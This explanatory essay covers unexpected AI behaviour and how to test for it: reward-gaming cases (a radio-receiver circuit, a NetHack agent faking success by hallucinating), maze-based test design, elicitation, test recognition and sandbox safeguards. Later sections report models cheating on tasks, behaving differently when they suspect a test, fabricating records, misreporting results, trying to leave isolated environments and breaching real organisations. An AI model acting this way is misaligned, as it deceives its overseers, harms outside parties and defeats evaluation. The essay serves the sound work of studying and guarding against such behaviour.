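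In the throwing task, a block thrown straight up from the ground falls short of the Spire, even at full speed. Six agents found that a block thrown during a jump also gains the speed of the jump, which the designers hadn't known. The height a block gains is proportional to the square of its launch speed, so 10% more speed gives about 21% more height, and the block also starts from higher up. One agent predicted that a block thrown on the way down would not go as high as usual, tested this, and was right. When the researchers deleted the trick from another agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

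Unlike the ant algorithm, this is a demonstrated capability, because the simulator determined whether the block landed. But the designers were surprised by a property of their own simulator. It is less surprising that a strong language model can notice an unusual throw and run a sensible experiment, and the agents didn't always do this well. One concluded that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no air.

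The comparison also doesn't show how much the lack of a task helped. The new agents had neither free time nor experience of the island, so 30 hours of almost any activity there might have helped. A third group could spend the same 30 hours there after being told to learn how the island works. If its members did as well on the four goals but never tried throwing in mid-jump, that would be a good reason to leave some agents without a task.

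## Abilities found by accident

The designers of the simulated island didn't know about the mid-jump throw, but they had set out to see what the agents would do. Other researchers have found unexpected behaviour while working on something else. They usually fix the experiment and run it again, so they publish few of these accidents. The published accounts resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes a single unusual patient.

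Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published what they believe is the first collection of reports of surprising results from their field, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In digital evolution, a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and usually keeps those that score best. Researchers submitted 90 stories, and the collection contains the 32 that the editors call their "greatest hits".

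Designers working with a simulated six-legged robot wanted a stock of different gaits, so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly find one that still worked. Their program searched for the fastest gait for each combination of six values, the share of time that each foot touched the ground. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground. The designers thought this was impossible because they assumed a robot needs its feet to walk, but the program found a gait for it. When they watched the video, they saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

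*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI in general, with 26 stories from the work of over 100 researchers. It leaves out nearly all staged tests, in which testers create a situation to see whether a model will, for example, blackmail someone. A staged test may push a model towards the behaviour the tester is looking for. Most of the researchers in these stories were not looking for the behaviour they found.

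The new collection includes a case similar to the elbow-walker. Batra and colleagues removed a rule that ended each trial when a simulated humanoid sank below a certain height. The humanoid then fell over and slid along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance as support for their view that creativity is the rule among AI agents. But both programs were searching for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, including none. Their designers had in effect asked for a way to move without feet, so it is less surprising that both found one.

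### Ten dimensions instead of nine

In March 2014, Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in physics, wanted a computer to design experiments with entangled photons. Entangled photons share a joint quantum state, so measurements on them give linked results. In Krenn's simplified explanation, two photons with two-dimensional entanglement are both red and, at the same time, both green until someone measures them. Three-dimensional entanglement adds a third colour.

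Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, call the program Melvin. It arranged simulated laboratory components at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and reported the state if all the photons were maximally entangled. It also saved useful arrangements as parts for later designs. It still relied heavily on random search, according to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022).

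Krenn allowed Melvin two crystals, each of which could produce a photon pair with three possible colours. Combining the pairs gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ possibilities, which he took to be the limit. When Krenn came back a week later, Melvin had found a state with ten dimensions.

Krenn worked out the explanation after several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In Melvin's design, either the first crystal or the second produces all four photons, and both possibilities exist in superposition. The photons' source is then another property that can be entangled, and Krenn's calculation had left it out.

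Leonard Mandel's group had used this technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn hadn't known about it. He says nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement before. He and his colleagues then generalised the idea by hand and published it in a paper, though he says none of them had invented it.

They also counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources, and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. The same numbers appear in graph theory, the mathematics of points connected by lines, as the number of ways to schedule a tournament for two, four, six and eight teams. Every team plays in every round and meets every other team once, and the order of the rounds doesn't matter. Physicists can now describe such photon experiments as graphs and use graph theory to answer questions about them.

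Krenn hadn't anticipated the result, though he had wanted more complex entanglement. Finding it took no great ingenuity, because the simulator contained the physics but not Krenn's assumption about the crystals, and the rule for reporting a state allowed more than nine dimensions. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) credits the program's surprising solutions with new concepts in physics, and Melvin's designs have led to about a dozen laboratory experiments.

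### A radio instead of an oscillator

A false assumption can also make a scoring rule fail. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used digital evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. The program chose how to connect transistors on a real circuit board. Bird and Layzell had left out capacitors, which usually set the timing of that signal, to force the program to find an unusual design.

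Their scoring rule rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, for matching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping that frequency steady. They hoped rewarding any signal would give evolution something to improve on.

One circuit scored almost perfectly, but when Bird and Layzell viewed its output on an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, they saw the frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver, with metal tracks on the board serving as an antenna and transistors amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. It scored well because the scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some radio signals stayed steady for that long.

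Bird and Layzell had assumed that any signal at the output would come from the circuit itself. They thought they were searching only through ways to connect the transistors, but a circuit's score also depended on what else was in the room. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar surprise in an earlier experiment by Adrian Thompson, who evolved a circuit that could tell two frequencies apart. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature, and it got worse when he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit.

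### An imaginary Oracle

An unexpected result in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, came partly from a foundation model, which is a large, general-purpose model such as a language model. In one task, an agent earns a reward for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. Agents that receive only this reward hardly ever get there, so they have nothing to learn from.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second source of reward. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which was better. They then trained a reward program on its answers. The agent learned by trial and error to maximise

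$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2 r,$$

where $r_{\text{int}}$ is the reward based on Llama 2's preferences, $r$ is the reward from the task, and the two $\alpha$s set how much each counts.

The agent succeeded in about 30% of games on a task where nobody had made real progress without human demonstrations. The researchers had expected it to fight its way down to the Oracle, but they found that it almost never left the first level.

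1. The agent survived, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, one of the game's many monsters.
2. It killed the mould and ate it, which causes hallucinations.
3. While it was hallucinating, other monsters appeared to it as random characters. It found one and avoided attacking it.
4. If the agent survived and the monster eventually took on the Oracle's appearance, the software recorded a success.

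Whoever wrote the success check assumed that anything that looked like the Oracle was the Oracle. The agent that learned the trick of eating the mould was a separate neural network from Llama 2, which never played the game. Llama 2's only role was to compare messages before the agent's training began.

### What a case report can show

A well-documented case proves that a behaviour is possible under the conditions in which it occurred. That is sometimes enough. One valid design with ten dimensions refutes a limit of nine, no matter how many useless designs Melvin tried first. But someone who wants to use an agent also needs to know how often it will exploit a mistake in its instructions, and whether it will do so in other settings.

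Nobody can answer these questions from the collections, because they leave out the uneventful runs. Twenty-six surprises would be a lot in 100 experiments but hardly any in a million, and nobody has counted the experiments. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so a researcher whose experiment went as expected would have had nothing to send. The request also favored alarming stories, so their share of the collection reflects the request more than how often AI behaves alarmingly.

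Publication habits, by contrast, lead to undercounting. Lehman and colleagues note that scientific papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, that surprises often have nothing to do with the research question, and that many scientists consider surprise too subjective to publish. Most cases may therefore never become known. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, which may well be true, but their collection can't establish it.

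Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised. Even better, researchers could write down what they expect before each experiment and later count how often they were wrong. This would provide the missing records of uneventful runs and guard against hindsight, which makes a surprise seem obvious once someone has explained it.

Retelling can also change the details. Dharna and colleagues give the NetHack agent's success rate as 40%, but the original 2023 paper reports about 30%. Dharna and colleagues also describe 16 of their 26 stories as newly documented, including the NetHack story, which Klissarov and colleagues had already published along with its mechanism. The new accounts add details and first-hand recollections, but not all 16 cases were previously unknown.

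### Turning a case into an assay

A tester can find out what caused an unexpected behaviour and how general it is by restoring the original conditions, changing one factor, and counting how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. Klissarov and colleagues did part of this for NetHack.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward from the task only, without Llama 2's preferences | The agent doesn't discover the trick |
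| Different wording, with nearly the same meaning, in the instructions to Llama 2 | The agent learns to go down and find the real Oracle |
| Success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating | Agents still succeed, but less often |

Agents without Llama 2's preferences made no progress on the task by any route, so they may have been too weak to find the trick. This limits what we can conclude from removing the preferences. Excluding hallucinations is more informative because it shows that the training method can produce agents that find the real Oracle. The first agent's behaviour was therefore a tendency that depended on the loophole, and it is little evidence of the method's limits.

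Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models can "supercharge" the exploitation of faulty rewards, and they give this case as an example. Llama 2's preferences probably did help the agent live long enough to find the trick. But with a slightly different prompt, the same model also produced an agent that did what the designers wanted, so the outcome evidently depended on details that nobody had thought important.

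Two wordings are too few to show how often this happens. A tester could write 20 versions of the instructions with the same meaning, train ten agents on each, and count how many learn to eat the mould. If agents trained on the same version usually did the same thing, but results differed between versions, the wording would be decisive. If agents trained on the same version differed as much as agents trained on different ones, chance in training would be the better explanation.

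The radio circuit would be easier to test. Bird and Layzell could have switched off the nearby computers, or put the board in a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and checked whether the signal disappeared. To find out how often evolution produces circuits that pick up radio signals, they could have evolved 20 circuits inside the enclosure and 20 outside it. Sampling the output for two seconds instead of two milliseconds, with everything else unchanged, would have shown how much the short measurement contributed to the result.

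### Evaluations that reached real systems

In 2026, AI companies disclosed accidents of this kind that affected outsiders. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The testers set out to measure hacking skill but also learned about other abilities. Testers who call an environment isolated therefore have to check that nothing inside it can get out, just as Bird and Layzell needed to check for radio signals getting in.

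## How to build a test and read its result

A very small maze is enough to test whether a language-model agent can get round an obstacle in an unfamiliar space. Suppose 20 rooms form a ring, each with a made-up name such as "dovik". Every room has two exits, "blick" and "sarn". One always leads clockwise and the other anticlockwise, but the agent doesn't know which. In each room it receives the room's name and a number, which is the distance to the goal in rooms by the shorter route. The prompt tells the agent to find the goal but doesn't explain the number. The agent starts six rooms from the goal in one direction and 14 in the other.

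The invented names keep the agent from using what it has read about kitchens and corridors. The maze is also simple enough for the tester to calculate how well blind search would do.

### The open ring

The standard of comparison is a walker that picks an exit at random. Let $T_k$ be the average number of moves it needs when the goal is $k$ rooms away in one direction and $20-k$ in the other. One move takes it to $k-1$ or $k+1$ with equal probability, so

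$$T_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(T_{k-1} + T_{k+1}), \qquad T_0 = T_{20} = 0.$$

The solution is $T_k = k(20-k)$. The average of the two neighbouring values is $k(20-k)-1$, and adding the one move gives $k(20-k)$ again. From six rooms away, the walker therefore needs $6 \times 14 = 84$ moves on average.

Suppose the agent averages 12 moves. (This and its other results in the maze are illustrative.) Its search efficiency is the base-10 logarithm of the walker's number of moves divided by the agent's, which is $\log_{10}(84/12) = \log_{10} 7 \approx 0.85$. An agent that always took the shortest route would score 1.15.

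A single run of 12 moves would prove little, because a random walker reaches the goal in 12 moves or fewer about 9% of the time. An average of 12 moves over 20 runs would be very unlikely by chance.

### A blocked passage

The tester now closes the passage between the third and fourth rooms on the short route, which are three rooms and two rooms from the goal. The number still gives the distance round the ring as if the passage were open. An agent that takes the short route gets down to 3 and can go no further. It has to turn back and let the number rise to 10, on the far side of the ring, before it falls again. (A number that gave the distance along the open route would fall with every step back.)

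For the random walker, the ring has become a line with the barrier at one end and the goal 17 rooms away. Let $B_j$ be the average number of moves it needs from $j$ rooms away from the barrier. The same averaging rule applies as before, except that at the barrier there is only one way to go, so $B_0 = 1 + B_1$. With $B_{17} = 0$, the solution is $B_j = 17^2 - j^2$. The walker starts three rooms from the barrier and needs

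$$17^2 - 3^2 = (17-3)(17+3) = 14 \times 20 = 280$$

moves on average. If it could also try the closed exit and lose a move each time, it would need 294. The agent has to pay the same price for the same mistake, since Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that an unfairly handicapped random walker makes a system look more intelligent than it is.

An agent that only ever lowers the number gets stuck at the barrier. Suppose our agent takes 28 moves, which gives a score of $\log_{10}(280/28) = 1.0$. This is higher than its score in the open ring, although it needs more than twice as many moves, because the barrier slows the random walker by a larger factor. A tester should therefore report the number of moves as well as the score.

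The score must also include failed runs. Suppose the agent arrives in 28 moves half the time and otherwise wanders until the tester stops it after 500. Leaving out the failures would still give a score of 1.0, but the average over all runs is 264 moves, about as many as the random walker needs.

### What each control rules out

Both scores look respectable, but some very simple rules would do better.

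| | Average moves, open ring | Average moves, blocked ring |
|---|---|---|
| Pick exits at random | 84 | 280 |
| Turn round whenever the number rises | 7 | Never arrives |
| Keep using one exit and turn round only at a barrier | 10 | 17 |
| The illustrative agent | 12 | 28 |

A walker that keeps to one exit takes 6 or 14 moves in the open ring, depending on the direction. In the blocked ring it takes 14 moves, or 20 if it starts towards the barrier. This rule beats the agent in both mazes without using the number. The scores therefore show only that the agent doesn't move at random, and the tester needs controls to find out what it does instead.

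In one control, the tester removes the number. If the agent still needs about 12 and 28 moves, it didn't need to know its distance from the goal, and a habit of keeping to one exit could explain its success. If the agent does much worse, the number was helping it in some way.

The number in each room might help the agent for reasons unrelated to the distance it gives. For example, seeing the number change might prompt the agent to keep notes. To rule this out, the tester shuffles the numbers among the rooms at the start of each run. Each room keeps its number throughout the run, so the agent can still use it as a landmark, but the number no longer gives the distance. If the agent does well with the real numbers and badly with the shuffled ones, it is using the distances they give.

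The records of individual runs can show how the agent uses the numbers. If its first move in the open ring is in the wrong direction, the number rises from 6 to 7. An agent that follows the number should then turn round, while one that keeps to its exit continues for another 13 rooms. Suppose the agent turns round at 7 in the open ring, but after meeting the barrier it keeps going as the number rises through 7, 8, 9 and 10. Neither of the simple rules in the table produces both behaviours, so this would be much better evidence of a detour than a score of 1.0.

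Next, the tester renames the rooms, because the old names might have happened to run in alphabetical order, or one might have sounded like a word for "goal". New names also stop the agent from reusing notes about the old maze. The tester should also swap the exits' names and the order in which the prompt lists the exits, because a model may favour whatever comes first, as Claude did with the potions.

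Testing the agent in a second layout, such as a four-by-five grid of rooms, shows whether its method works only in rings. In a grid, an agent that always takes the same exit soon reaches a wall. The tester has to recalculate the random walker's average for the grid, most easily by simulation.

One more check is to put the goal in an adjacent location and tell the agent which exit to take. This tests basic movement, as the food-retrieval tests in the Animal-AI arena do, and shows whether a failure at the barrier might have a simpler cause, such as commands in the wrong format. It makes sense to run this check first.

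### What a number of runs can show

Suppose that another agent passes the movement check but fails all of 20 independent runs in the blocked ring. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of 20 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

If an agent fails in all 20 runs of a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 13.9%, so it could still succeed in about one in seven runs. To bring the limit below 1%, the tester would need 299 runs without a success. Even then, a user who runs the agent a million times could get almost 10,000 successes.

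The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 20 runs of that prompt give no more information than one. Runs that share notes are not independent either. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, and another prompt could raise the success rate from zero to 90% without contradicting it.

Reporting the best of several runs causes the opposite error. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails three times in a row with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so its best-of-three success rate is 48.8%. With ten runs, the rate is 89%. Even the random walker, which rarely crosses the open ring in 12 moves, would cross it at least once in three runs about 25% of the time.

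A best-of-three figure is useful when someone can check each attempt and discard the failures, as a burglar can when trying three keys. But the tester has to state the number of attempts and give the control condition the same number. Runs varied widely in the alien worlds of *ExplorationBench*, which also warns against confusing the best complete run with a count of every task that any run solved. If three runs each solve a different third of the tasks, the best run scores 33%, but the combined count is 100%.

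### Exploring first, then confirming

Someone looking for abilities that nobody anticipated can't choose every measure in advance. A tester reading the records of the blocked runs might notice that the agent turned back before it reached the barrier in 6 of 20 runs, as if it had foreseen the problem. That would be worth knowing, but the tester could just as easily have noticed that the agent did best in rooms with short names, or that it wrote longer notes before it succeeded.

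If a tester checks 20 such patterns and none is real, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false find is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

assuming that the patterns are independent. A tester who reads records freely may check hundreds without counting them. This doesn't make the reading a mistake, since it may be the only way to get the idea, but the runs that suggested the idea can't also serve as the evidence for it.

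To test whether the agent foresees the barrier, the tester would first write down what counts as turning back early, how many runs there will be, and what result would count against foresight. The new runs should include open rings, which have no barrier. If the agent turns back just as often in those, its early turns probably have nothing to do with foreseeing a barrier. Moving the barrier would also show whether the early turns depend on the barrier's position.

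The number of runs matters because a tester who keeps checking the results can stop at a lucky moment. Checking the data five times at even intervals, each time with a 5% threshold, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Some statistical methods correct for repeated checks, but the tester has to choose one before starting.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows why it helps to write predictions down. The study compared scaffolds, another word for harnesses, on a benchmark for AI assistants. Starace correctly predicted that changing the scaffold would move a model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Two other predictions failed, including the reasonable one that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Without a written record, Starace could have missed these failures in hindsight.

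### Bringing out a capability

Starace's largest gap was 28 points, for a single model on the harder tasks. A typical gap was smaller, but one this large can make a model look unable to do something it can do. Keeping more of a model's earlier reasoning had an even larger effect in the ARC games. Testers should therefore make a serious effort to bring out an ability, which evaluators call elicitation, before concluding that a model lacks it.

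The best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, and wrote 20 versions of the question. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five versions, 21,699 in all, on a fifth of the transcripts. Such a large search will find some combinations that work only by luck, so they also checked the chosen questions on transcripts not used to choose them. A fixed set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1 understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

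Choosing a prompt for each model helps testers find out what each can do, but makes the models harder to compare. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that comparing models requires a shared scaffold, and that separately optimised scaffolds turn the test into a comparison of whole agent systems. A tester can report results from both setups. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test system that does something similar for prompts, always running a baseline prompt alongside the improved one and storing the prompt with the result. Before optimising anything, the system's builders also run a null agent, which does none of the work, to check that the scoring rule doesn't reward it.

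In the ring maze, the tester might explain the number, let the agent draw a map, or tell it that the shortest way may be closed. The first two seem fair, but the third gives away much of the answer. If the agent succeeds only with that hint, it can take a detour once someone has suggested it, which is a different ability from finding one.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raises the same difficulty. If a model succeeds afterwards, the training may have brought out a latent ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for this distinction. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a practical test. The researchers train a copy of the model for 100 steps but allow only a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of its parameters, the numbers that determine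 its behaviour, to change. They compare it with a copy in which all of them can change:

$$R = \frac{\text{score with a fraction } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{score with all the parameters}}.$$

Suppose the limited copy shows a behaviour in 30% of its answers and the unrestricted copy in 60%, so $R$ is 0.5. This alone is weak evidence that the model already had the behaviour, because some behaviours are easy to learn. The researchers repeat the training with models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour, and with unrelated behaviours. If the other models reach an $R$ of only 0.1, the first model probably already had something that helped it learn, though this may have been a related skill rather than the behaviour itself.

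### Abilities that chat training may hide

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to answer questions helpfully and politely. *run evals on base models too* argues that testers who use only the finished chatbot may miss abilities. For example, written records of chess mostly consist of moves in order, so a model may play better when it continues such a record than when a user asks it for a move.

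A more surprising example is recognising who wrote a text. Identifying the writer makes the next word easier to predict, so training a base model on prediction favours this ability. *Truesight* suggests that later training may discourage a model from naming the author even if it could. If so, a chatbot that answers "I can't tell" may still be able to infer who the author is.

Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning changed a model's underlying abilities very little, and that further training could revive abilities that seemed lost. But these were controlled experiments on artificial tasks. The evidence on authorship is mostly anecdotal, and people are more likely to share a correct guess than a wrong one.

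A fair comparison must give each version of a model a prompt format that suits it. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that base models need several worked examples in the prompt, because they can't handle a question on its own. To test authorship recognition, an experimenter could collect 100 unpublished drafts by people whose other writing is public, and remove names and other obvious clues. The base model would continue each draft until it produced a signature, and the chatbot would be asked to name the author. A third version, a chatbot fine-tuned to guess who wrote other texts, would show whether a little training can remove the chatbot's tendency to avoid guessing. If the base model and the fine-tuned chatbot did equally well and the ordinary chatbot did much worse, chat training had probably hidden the ability. Outside testers often can't run this test, because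 companies don't usually release the base versions of their strongest models.

### Systems that recognise a test

Models can also hold back or change their behaviour because they recognise a test. Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models recognise tests when asked directly, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each company's family.

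Part of the difference comes from writing style. All the judges tended to rate conversations involving Claude models as more like real use, whoever the user was. The model that produced the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real conversations, so a judge that seems to detect tests may partly be responding to which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues also point out that a model might answer dishonestly, and that their method doesn't show how often models consider the question unprompted.

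Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes one of the clearest experiments, though also one of the smallest. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made hardly any difference (57% and 53%). Because nothing else changed, the line must have caused the drop, but perhaps by reminding the model of the rules rather than by making it recognise a test. peralice used a single environment and calls the result very tentative.

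Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a larger study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models heed warnings and compared the results with similar situations from real programming sessions. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions. All six did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

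A likely reason is that many models misunderstood the test's purpose. Those that guessed it correctly heeded the warnings in 61.3% of runs. Those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text heeded them in only 22.8%, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. However, the researchers didn't assign these guesses, so some third factor, such as an unclear scenario, may have led models both to misread the purpose and to ignore the warnings. The researchers also say that the tests only approximately match the real sessions.

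Other results show weaker effects. According to a review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were in a test. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour for Claude Opus 4.8. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its environments very rarely mentioned a test, though they may have recognised one without saying so.

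Measuring how often a model recognises a test doesn't show how that recognition changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that recognising a test influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is reasonable because a model that becomes more careful in tests and one that becomes reckless would need opposite corrections. To estimate the effect, testers can vary the signs of a test, as peralice did, or alter the model's internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the internal signals for recognition also changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

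An agent is unlikely to mistake a ring of rooms called "dovik" for real work. This matters little if the tester wants to know whether the agent can take a detour, as long as the agent has reason to try. But if the tester wants to know whether the agent tends to obey signs that forbid entry, an agent that thinks the sign is part of a puzzle may ignore it, even if it would obey a real one.

### What a sandbox needs

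An agent in the ring maze needs only two commands, but tests for unexpected abilities often give an agent a computer with files and programs. The sandbox for such a test needs as much care as the task.

The tester has to check that the sandbox is isolated rather than rely on a setting labelled "no internet". Before the agent starts, someone should try to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox, including by indirect routes such as the service that installs software. The sandbox should contain no working passwords for real systems. The incidents of 2026 show what can happen without these precautions, and an agent can cause such an incident without attacking anyone. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits caught models trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes as one of several layers of defence.

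A full log contains every prompt, action and result, along with the model and harness versions, the settings and the random seeds. A program outside the sandbox should write it so that the agent can't change it. The agent's own account is not enough, since the same audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. At first, peralice mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for grading errors because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

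After each run, the tester has to restore everything to its starting state, including the agent's notes and any files left by background programs. A simple way to check this is to send the same series of commands to the sandbox before and after a reset and compare the logs. If the logs differ, the next run may not be independent. If the agent is meant to learn over many sessions, the tester can keep its notes and reset the rest, as in the island experiment.

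Actions should have realistic consequences inside the sandbox. A deleted file should stay deleted, and a message to a simulated colleague should get a reply consistent with earlier ones. According to Infobae, stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool results, which can reveal that they are being tested even if the tester built the test from real conversations. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model and concluded that tests should resemble real use in duration as well as in the kind of work. A ten-minute test is unlikely to reveal behavior that appears only after an agent has worked for two days.

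Finally, the tester should decide in advance when to stop. This includes setting the number of runs and the limit on moves in each, such as the 500 in the ring maze. For safety, the tester should also decide which events end a run at once, such as an attempt to contact an outside system, and who has the authority to stop all the other runs. An automatic monitor has to be able to cut the agent off, because an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the log. If one of these events ends a run, the tester should save a copy of the sandbox before resetting it, because the event may be the unexpected behaviour the tester was looking for.
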